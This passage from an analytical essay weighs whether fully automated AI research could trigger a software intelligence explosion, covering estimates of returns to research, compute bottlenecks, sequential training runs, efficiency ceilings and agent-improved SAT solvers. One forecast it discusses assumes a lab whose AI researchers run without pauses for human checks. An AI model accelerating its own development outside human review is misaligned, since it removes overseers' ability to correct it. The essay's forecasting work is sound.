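For research inside AI companies, Christiano has the better case. Several of Yudkowsky's reasons for doubting that weaker AI will have much effect concern outside obstacles, such as the time regulators take to approve a vaccine. AI companies don't need a regulator's permission to have AI write their test code, and they already use AI this way. Even Yudkowsky's scenario begins with a system that tentatively helps build smaller AI systems. But this doesn't rule out a late insight that suddenly makes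 mediocre automated researchers excellent, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast transition at about one in three.

### A steeper curve or a jump

Premise 3 can be true without a workforce of millions, because even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range would break the old trend. If a program's efficiency used to double every two years, it would double every year at the low end and every three months at the median. If premise 3 is false, the most likely reason is that people remain necessary for a substantial part of the work, in which case more copies or faster ones can't raise research effort very far.

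Gradual automation would spread this change unevenly over years. If AI took over another tenth of the work each year, the pace of progress in the table would reach 1.4 times the old pace after five years, 2.8 times after nine and 5.5 times after ten. About 60% of the acceleration would come in the final year. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first five years would badly underestimate progress in the last five.

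Progress could still be smooth, since more or faster copies would make improvements more frequent rather than larger. AI with excellent research taste could be an exception if it found ideas that people would have missed for years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, but leaves the question open.

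Customers could still see jumps, because they see only finished releases. If a laboratory works at eight times the old pace and releases a new system every six months, each release contains as much progress as four years at the old pace. Research effort may also rise in steps, because an improvement that requires training a new model adds nothing to the automated workforce until the training is finished. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies this delay, the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop, as a major limit on how explosive growth can become.

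## Whether the speed-up would sustain itself

A company that hands its research to AI systems gets faster progress at once, but whether the pace keeps rising depends on what the research improves. If the AI systems worked on a SAT solver, research effort would stay at the level the company had set, because a better solver can't do research on SAT solvers. Progress would follow the path calculated earlier for a hundredfold rise in Stockfish's tests, a burst that fades as improvements get harder to find. If the AI systems work on AI software, each gain in efficiency lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, and that extra effort could offset the rising difficulty.

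### The simplest feedback loop

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software efficiency A doubles, the chips can run twice as many copies, so research effort I is proportional to A. Choosing units that make the two equal, and putting A in place of I in the Jones law, gives

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · A^λ = θ · A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, because the exponent is then positive, and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1. For a solver, any positive r gives steady progress as long as somebody keeps adding researchers. Here nobody adds any from outside, so whether growth accelerates or dies away depends on whether r is above or below 1.

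Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their report for Forethought, illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency the first time, after which the same chips can run two such researchers. In one version of the story, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. In the other, it needs one and a half times as many:

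| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (×3 each time) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5 each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in both versions. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers has doubled in the meantime. In the accelerating version, the waiting times add up to eight months, however many doublings there are. Efficiency would then become infinite at eight months, so the formula must fail before that.

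Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that if efficiency first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings raise efficiency about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3, the four later doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Five estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for chess and for the four fields in which they had counted authors:

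| Field | Estimate of r | 90% interval | Growth of efficiency ÷ growth of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.825 | about 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.51 |

(The interval for chess follows from its standard error of 0.15.)

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT lies entirely above 1. For linear programming, the chance that r exceeds 1 is only slightly above 50%. Solvers and chess engines don't do research, so their figures measure how quickly difficulty rose relative to effort in those fields, which is at best an analogy for AI software.

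The chess estimate has the most data behind it, and it is also the only one below 1. Dividing growth rates would have put it at 2.4, comfortably on the other side of the line. The size of the error follows from the equation for how the growth rate changes, given earlier as λ·n − β·g, where g is the growth rate of efficiency and n that of effort. Rearranged, it becomes

g/n = r − (rate of change of ln g)/(β·n)

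The last term is zero when growth is steady, but it raises the ratio when progress is slowing. For Stockfish, with g at 55% and n at 23%, the fitted exponents imply that the growth rate was falling by about 17% a year. The last term is therefore 0.17 / (0.476 × 0.23), or roughly 1.6, and adding it to 0.82 gives 2.4. So two thirds of the apparent returns came from progress that the growth in testing could not have sustained.

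Nobody can make this correction for the other four fields, because each estimate rests on a single data point, the average growth of efficiency over the whole period. One average cannot show whether growth was slowing. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method, starting from a very wide range of possible values for r, with 90% of the probability between about 0.03 and 37. They then gave more weight to the values that made the observed average likely. This narrowed the range greatly, but the result depends on the starting assumptions, which treated exponential growth of both effort and efficiency as typical, and Stockfish did not fit that pattern. Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and warn that the intervals leave out some of the uncertainty, since one observation cannot test whether the model is right.

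If the other ratios were too high by the same factor as the one for chess, the true values would be about 0.5 for computer vision and linear programming, 0.6 for reinforcement learning and 1.4 for SAT. That would put both AI fields below the threshold of 1, though there is no particular reason to expect the same error everywhere.

### From human effort to AI effort

Eth and Davidson read the estimates more optimistically, concluding that r is probably above 1 and that AI progress could accelerate on fixed hardware. They rely mainly on computer vision, because it is part of AI, and consider the other four less relevant to the most advanced systems. They also report that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the estimates, suggested that r is at least as high for large language models.

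That step assumes that a ratio measured on people applies to AI systems. β, the part of r that describes difficulty, is more likely to carry over than λ. As Yudkowsky said of computer chips, how hard the next improvement is to find does not depend on who is looking. But λ depends on the workers, and copies of one AI system may duplicate more or less of one another's work than people do. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they need an assumption here. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity of effort so that they can use the history of human research to predict the effect of AI research.

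The computer vision figure also measures something slightly different from what the feedback loop needs. It tracks the computation required to train a system, whereas the loop depends on how much research the trained systems can do on a given set of chips. And people achieved the recorded gains while their computers were getting bigger. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to correct for these differences one at a time:

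| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Gains made after the initial training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

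The first correction doubles the estimate. It is based on small machine learning experiments, which suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The correction for the larger machines multiplies r by 9/16, because efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months on one measure but every 16 months on another that held the level of performance fixed.

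The final estimate of r, 1.2, is close to the original 1.4 only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. A moderate change to any of them would be enough to push the result below 1, the level r must exceed for progress to accelerate. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, for example, labour and experiment compute matter equally. If both had grown at the same rate in the past, holding compute fixed would halve r, from 4 to 2, and the remaining corrections would then bring it to about 0.8. They reduce r by less because they think the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and growth in computing power had not let researchers run more of those. That argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect. They settle on a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate.

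### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden run a simulation many times, drawing values from this range and from their ranges for the initial speed-up, the contribution of additional copies working in parallel, and how far software is from its limits. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. In about 40%, three years of progress take four months or less.

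The forecast applies to a company that has fully automated its AI research, has a fixed amount of computing power and never pauses to let people check what is happening. It gives no probability that such a company will exist. "Three years of AI progress" means three years at the recent pace, from hardware and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so the simulated company, with its computing power fixed, has to make six years' worth of software progress.

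This 60% and the 60% chance that r is above 1 are separate results, and the first does not depend on the second as much as one might expect. At their median initial speed-up of eight times, six years of software progress would take nine months even if the pace never rose again. The following figures start from that speed-up and from a recent doubling time of three months, which counts gains in capability as well as in efficiency. They use the median λ of 0.3 for extra copies, hold r constant and ignore any ceiling:

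| r | Time needed for six years of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.6 years |
| 0.9 | 12 months |
| 1 | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months |
| 2.4 | 3 months |

An r of 0.9 would be just enough to fit three years of AI progress into one, although progress would slow throughout. At the median r of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, so most of the compression comes from the initial speed-up. But an r as low as 0.6 makes a large difference, because nearly all of the automated workforce's advantage disappears before the six years' worth of progress is complete.

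Someone could therefore accept this forecast while doubting that acceleration would sustain itself. The forecast depends more on the initial eightfold speed-up, which is based mostly on researchers' opinions. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

### Experiments instead of more fitting

Anson Ho, who worked on the five estimates of r, and the economist Parker Whitfill called for experiments in their 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The case for experiments is strong because labour and computing power grew together in AI, as they did in the Stockfish record, so better statistics cannot show what far more labour would achieve on the same computers. Davidson and Houlden had to rely on judgement for this, and their judgement changed r by more than the difference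 between acceleration and slowdown.

Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues describe a test in which an AI company would randomly give its teams different amounts of research labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but their answers would again be opinions.

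If teams with twice the labour and the same compute found efficiency gains 10% faster, the exponent on labour would be about 0.14 (2^0.14 is 1.10), less than half the 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use for extra copies. But an experiment lasting a few months would measure only this immediate response. Estimating r would also require long records, because how quickly improvements get harder becomes visible after efficiency has risen many times over.

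### A general condition

In the simplest loop, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. In reality it might add much less, since people and experiments still do part of the work, or more, if better AI systems have better ideas. Cunningham and colleagues (whose paper appeared in September 2026) allow for this by splitting the loop into its links. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. AI progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if

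returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

This follows from the Jones law as before. Suppose 1% more efficiency raises AI capability by c%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by e%. Effort then rises in proportion to A^(c·e), and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ·c·e − β). It increases if λ·c·e > β, or equivalently if r·e·c > 1. In the simplest loop, e·c = 1.

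For example, let r be 1.4 and c be 1. If AI systems contribute so little to research that 1% more capability adds only 0.5% to effort, e is 0.5, the product of the three is 0.7, and any burst fades. If AI systems later do all the research and e rises to 1, the product becomes 1.4 and progress accelerates, even though the research is just as difficult. Automation can therefore speed up progress for years but start a self-sustaining acceleration only when it is nearly complete.

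Cunningham and colleagues measure the returns to research, r, defined as before, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They calculate the growth rate of research effort as an average of the growth in researchers, experiment compute and the computation that runs AI researchers, weighted by spending. Their figure could therefore contain the same kind of error as the 2.4 for chess.

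The response of research effort to AI capability is the hardest to measure. The direct method is to measure how much a more capable AI speeds up whole research projects. The alternative is to use the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI researchers. If the company spends efficiently and this share is 10%, then 1% more AI researchers would raise research effort by 0.1%. Multiplying this by the percentage increase in AI researchers that would be as useful as 1% more capability gives the effect of 1% more capability. But AI companies do not publish this share, and the estimate would be wrong if the budget were poorly allocated.

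How capability responds to software efficiency is easier to estimate, because researchers have studied how capability rises with the computation used in training. Those studies apply directly if doubling software efficiency improves capability as much as doubling computation does. But the two may not be equivalent. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, better algorithms could improve capability less on a fixed set of computers than past trends suggest.

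The values of e and c depend on the scale used to measure capability, but their product does not, so the condition does not require an agreed unit of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the total product below 1 so far.

### How an acceleration could end or spread

None of the three quantities has to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to be better at improving some parts of AI software than others, which could produce a growth spurt. For example, if a program spends half its computation on each of two necessary steps and AI systems can improve only one of them, doubling that step's efficiency makes the whole program 1.33 times as efficient. A second doubling brings the total to 1.6, and further doublings can never bring it above 2. The spurt ends unless AI systems learn to improve the other step too.

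An acceleration could also stay limited to AI software. The loop requires only the skills used in AI research, such as writing code and testing it against a clear measure. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems may get better at these tasks much faster than at work whose results are hard to check, so AI software could improve faster and faster while the effect on the wider economy lagged.

However, all of this assumes a fixed supply of computers. Erdil and colleagues work out a growth model in which better technology raises output, part of the output buys more capital, and the capital does the research. Growth then accelerates if r + α is above 1, where α is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more capital. If α is 0.3, even the chess estimate of r, 0.825, would be enough. This larger loop would be slower because it requires building chips and data centres, but it could still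 accelerate growth if r is below 1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a related model to compare how strongly a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. Progress becomes self-amplifying when the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1. More staff or chips speed up progress but leave the ratio unchanged, just as a larger θ in the Jones law raises the growth rate without affecting λ − β. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that progress is self-amplifying. A company could also cross the threshold without noticing, because the amplification is very weak at first, and rising difficulty could later push the company back below it.

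Burtsev also shows that the threshold may apply to a group of laboratories rather than to each one. Suppose that in each of two laboratories, an improvement leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement in the same laboratory. Neither could sustain an acceleration on its own. But if each improvement also leads to 0.4 times as much in the other laboratory, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the total is 1.1 and the two accelerate together. A company that measured only the further improvement in its own laboratory would find 0.7 and wrongly conclude that no acceleration was under way.

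## Computation, elapsed time and ceilings as remaining limits

More efficient software lets the company run more AI researchers, but they also need computers to test their ideas. If the company buys no new ones, the growing workforce has to share the same experiment compute, and each additional researcher is likely to add less. Premise 4, that nothing else would hold progress to the old pace, depends largely on how much less each one adds.

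### Labour and computation as complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A bakery with one oven gains little from its twentieth baker. Economists describe the cases in between with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For software research it is

pace of progress = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

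L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both relative to today's level, so L, K and the pace all start at 1. The labour share, a, is the percentage by which the pace rises if labour rises by 1% from today's level. ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes L^a · K^(1−a), so extra labour always raises the pace. With a labour share of one half, this is the square root Davidson and Houlden assume. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of computation puts a ceiling on the pace.

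Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through the case of ρ = −0.2 with a labour share of one half. Computation stays at 1, and L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the second half of the bracket is left, and the pace is 0.5^(1/−0.2), or 2⁵, which is 32. Any number of AI researchers, however clever, could therefore speed up progress only about 30-fold. Even getting close to that takes an enormous workforce:

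| Increase in labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000-fold | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The ceiling itself is very sensitive to both parameters:

| ρ | Labour share 0.3 | Labour share 0.5 | Labour share 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 35 | 1,024 | about 170,000 |
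| −0.2 | 6 | 32 | 412 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 20 |
| −1 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.3 |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives a ceiling between about 2 and 100 if the labour share is one half. He assumes that share because AI companies spend heavily on both researchers and chips. If a company spends efficiently, the labour share should equal labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training AI models went on researchers' pay. With a labour share of one third and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling drops from 32 to less than 8.

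If ρ is negative, extra labour eventually almost stops raising the pace of progress. Improvements still get harder to find, so progress slows even if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that growth could then keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as software improved. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

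### Would a shortage of experiments stop the loop?

Epoch AI made this case in a blog post that Davidson quotes. It used a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), at 0.7. This means that when workers become 1% more expensive relative to equipment, firms raise their ratio of equipment to workers by 0.7%. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, this gives a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that the loop would fizzle out before software had become ten times as efficient, but added that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research.

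Davidson considers a shortage of computation the best objection to a self-sustaining acceleration, but doubts that factory data can establish how strong the objection is. In many of the studies, the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas the forecast involves increases of a thousandfold or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of workers thinking faster or having better ideas. They mostly cover effects within a year or so, but over longer periods firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and the measured ρ moves closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks, though that seems optimistic if the new way of working has to be tested with experiments.

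More specifically, he replies that abundant AI labour could help a laboratory make better use of the computers it has by designing each experiment more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early, removing waste from the code, and learning from smaller tests. The last is doubtful. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, although the technique became very important later.

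Davidson also argues that the relevant input to research is the number of experiments, not the amount of computation. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to research then grow during the feedback loop, which removes the ceiling.

This works only if experiments can stay at that level while the best systems improve. Suppose a useful test needs 1% of the computation used in the company's largest training run, and the company has enough computation for 100 such tests. If efficiency doubles, the tests and the largest run all produce better models, but the company can still run only 100 tests. Extrapolating from smaller tests would raise that number. But Whitfill and Wu point out that even a thousandfold one-off gain of this kind doesn't change whether the loop can sustain itself. To change that,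 the AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

Davidson replies that this version implies algorithmic progress should already have slowed, which it has not. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. One commenter answers that the number needn't have fallen within any one company. A company that goes from spending $1 million on a model to spending $100 million can still put half the larger sum into 500 tests at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson thinks the leading companies did scale up their largest runs faster than their total computation, but he is not confident.

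Another commenter raised a better objection to the simple version of the ceiling. If labour and raw computation were strong complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on computation as it became cheaper, and they plainly have not. Davidson found this objection compelling, but it is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because a company then has to keep buying more computation to run the same number of them.

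He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case computation would matter little early on and a great deal after several orders of magnitude of progress. This understates the early effect, since at a thousandfold increase in labour the two ends of that range already differ by a factor of three. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, meaning computation multiplied by software efficiency, could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Ho, who disagrees with him about mechanisms and is more worried about bottlenecks, gives about 15% for a similar amount of software progress, which is within his range.

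### An attempt to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace staff with computation should have responded by buying far more computation per employee, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions should have kept roughly the same mix.

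Treating raw computation as the input gave a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which would mean there is no ceiling. When the input was instead the number of experiments as large as the company's biggest training runs, the estimated σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would contribute nothing without additional experiments.

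Neither number deserves much weight. Companies don't publish how much computation they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed, both could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption in effect fixes the number of frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three.

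The favourable estimate of σ is also sensitive to how the price of computation is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated that price differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling. With a labour share of one half, that ceiling would be very high, around 300 times today's pace, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ of exactly 1.

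Cunningham and colleagues call the attempt inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the evidence on computation as mixed and say the answer depends on whether experiments need to grow along with the largest training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer theoretical paper, models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves both kinds of computation shortage to later work.

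### Software gains that need bigger computers

Computation could also hold back progress by limiting how much a good idea helps once someone has found it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model, singly and together, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Everything they tested, combined with published estimates for what they couldn't test, accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold.

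The missing gains seem to come from changes that help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of two designs, the LSTM, which was standard for language before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,400-fold. Two changes supplied 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more text. For models trained with about 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware gained in a decade.

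The extrapolation is very long, because the LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the 2023 runs, and the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's line. Scale dependence also occurs outside AI. In Fichte and colleagues' experiment, the newer SAT solvers had a much larger lead over the older ones on the newer machine.

Some of what researchers measured as better software may have been a side effect of bigger computers. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of identical modern Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. With no new invention, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. This matters for the feedback loop because progress of this kind would stop if hardware stopped growing, however many automated researchers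 a company had. New designs could still bring large gains, but researchers might fail to recognise them in small tests.

Ho thinks estimates of r are too high because they usually credit research effort with all of the gain in efficiency. But he also thinks AI software improves about tenfold a year, not threefold as some of these estimates assume, which would make them too low. Overall, he thinks scale dependence makes a self-sustaining acceleration less likely but doesn't rule it out.

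Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. A is again software efficiency, and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes capability ten times as high, but raising A further does nothing until the company gets more computers.

They also suggest a more hopeful possibility, that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of fixed hardware, but AI systems working under a fixed limit would. This is plausible, since university laboratories with small budgets already do some research of this kind. But it remains a guess, because hardly anyone has looked for such methods and there has been no long period of AI research on constant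 hardware to check it against.

Better training data may offer another way around the limit. Ho suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner or artificially generated data. One of his reasons is that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. If Ho is right, automated researchers could make progress by producing better data, although those gains may also depend on scale.

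### Tests that have to happen in order

A shortage of computers limits how many tests a laboratory can run at once. Even with unlimited computers, it would have to wait for the result of one test before using it to choose the next. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important source of such delays in AI, since the largest can take three months or more. Spreading a run over more chips shortens it only up to a point, because training adjusts the model in many steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before.

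Suppose a laboratory trains a model for 90 days, spends 30 days studying the result, and then starts the next one. It completes three cycles a year. If AI systems did the studying instantly, it would complete four. A million extra researchers could make each cycle more productive, but the laboratory would still complete only four a year.

Shorter runs would help far more. If training became ten times as efficient, the laboratory could reach the same capability in 9 days instead of 90 and complete about 40 cycles a year. It couldn't also use that gain to train a more capable model. Developers have generally preferred capability, but a laboratory with very fast researchers would have more reason to choose speed. It could also keep improving one model after its initial training instead of starting again each time. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities, but say there is no direct evidence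 on how strongly elapsed time would limit progress, or on how much these workarounds could help.

Davidson accepts that sequential experiments would slow progress somewhat, but doubts that they would keep the speed-up below tenfold, because no other science has reached a point where more research effort stopped being worthwhile. This comparison supports his view less than it seems to, because other sciences have never multiplied their labour a thousandfold while their equipment stayed the same.

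### Ceilings

More computers and more time would not much improve a program that is already close to the best possible. For a few problems, mathematicians have proved a limit on how good a program can be. A program that sorts a million items by comparing two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, so neither human nor AI researchers could reduce that worst case by more than 3%.

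Such a proof applies only to programs that work the way it assumes. Sorting numbers by their digits requires no comparisons, so the limit doesn't apply to it. SAT solvers are a more relevant example. In their basic form, the leading solvers reason by a method called resolution. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes. Tuning can't make such a solver fast on large versions of this puzzle, but a solver that uses the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable can finish quickly. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for all possible SAT solvers, so we don't know how much they could still improve.

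Hardware also limits how much some software can improve. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a particular chip. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel that is 50% efficient can at most double in speed, because it already reaches half of the chip's maximum performance. Other parts of AI software have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

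When AI systems can improve only one of a program's two necessary parts, the growth spurt described earlier ends as the other part comes to dominate the cost. If the two computing costs add up, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let A₁ be 5 and A₂ be 1.25. Then 1/A is 0.2 + 0.8, so A is 1, and the first part uses 20% of the computation. If the second part is the one that AI systems can improve, the gains run out like this:

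| Improvement in the second part | 1/A₁ + 1/A₂ | Overall efficiency | First part's share of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 + 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| 2-fold | 0.2 + 0.4 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10-fold | 0.2 + 0.08 | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100-fold | 0.2 + 0.008 | 4.8 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 0.2 + 0 | 5 | 100% |

If the second part is a kernel at 50% efficiency, the program can become at most 1.7 times as efficient. If the second part has no ceiling of its own, its first tenfold improvement makes the program 3.6 times as efficient, and all later improvements to that part add less than a further 1.4-fold. A laboratory that measured only the second part would see large gains throughout. Even a modest improvement in the first part would then be valuable. Doubling A₁ after the tenfold improvement would raise overall efficiency from 3.6 to 5.6.

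AI-driven progress therefore depends heavily on which parts of the software AI can improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where checking a change takes few resources, as with code that runs a finished model, and smaller ones where it takes many, as with new model designs. Kernels are quick to check but often have little room left for improvement. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers produced 72% of the gains they could account for, and its full benefit appeared only at large scale.

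### Cheap tests and expensive ones

These limits affect solvers and frontier AI to very different degrees. A SAT Competition test of 400 problems takes at most 83 minutes if each problem has its own processor, so a data centre with 100,000 processors could test more than 4,000 versions of a solver a day. Chess engines need more computation per test, but the games are independent, so adding machines shortens each test. The same data centre could supply the 600 years of processor time that Fishtest's first 15,000 tests used in a little over two days. In practice the tests would take longer, because developers build each change on those already accepted.

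In these fields, people with ideas could plausibly be what is in short supply, and large numbers of automated researchers could use far more computation than any solver team has had. The past pace of progress is therefore a weak guide to how fast solvers and engines could improve, unless few good ideas are left.

For frontier AI, the old pace is a better guide, though still not a firm limit. A full-scale test can occupy a large part of a company's computers for months, and past progress came while companies were rapidly adding computers. Without new hardware, automated researchers would have to make up for the loss of that growth before they could exceed the old pace. They would probably exceed it first on the parts of AI software that developers can test with as little computation as a solver, such as kernels and the code that runs finished models.

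## AI systems that have improved solvers, engines and training code

Since 2025, AI agents have done some of the same work that people did to produce past software progress. An agent here is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. The best-documented cases are in SAT solving, where tests take little compute and a small, trusted program can check every answer.

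### Rewriting a SAT solver

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that Nvidia researchers built to improve complete SAT solvers. It extends the approach of AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google system in which a language model repeatedly changes a program and tests the result. SATLUTION works on tens of thousands of lines in hundreds of files, whereas AlphaEvolve, according to the paper, works on a single file of up to a few hundred lines.

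The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one of Anthropic's Claude models planned changes and another wrote the code. The new solver had to compile, pass 115 simple tests and give verifiable answers to harder problems. It then ran on all 400 of the competition's problems, which took about an hour on 800 computers, and the results guided the next cycle. A full run at the competition's time limit needs at most 23 days on one processor, so the performance tests used at most four and a half years of processor time. That is less than 1% of the processor time that Fishtest used for its first 15,000 tests of Stockfish.

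Yu's team then tried the solvers on the 400 problems of the 2025 competition, which had played no part in their development:

| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SATLUTION's three best | 347, 345 and 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner | 334 |
| Kissat-public, the 2025 runner-up | 331 |

The winner and runner-up had solved 327 and 321 problems in the official competition, on different machines. The change of hardware therefore made a difference of seven to ten problems, compared with SATLUTION's lead of 13 over the winner. SATLUTION did not enter the competition, so its developers ran the test themselves. If they picked the three best solvers after seeing the 2025 results, the scores slightly overstate SATLUTION's performance. Only 184 of the 400 problems were new submissions, by Codel and colleagues' count, and the rest came from older collections.

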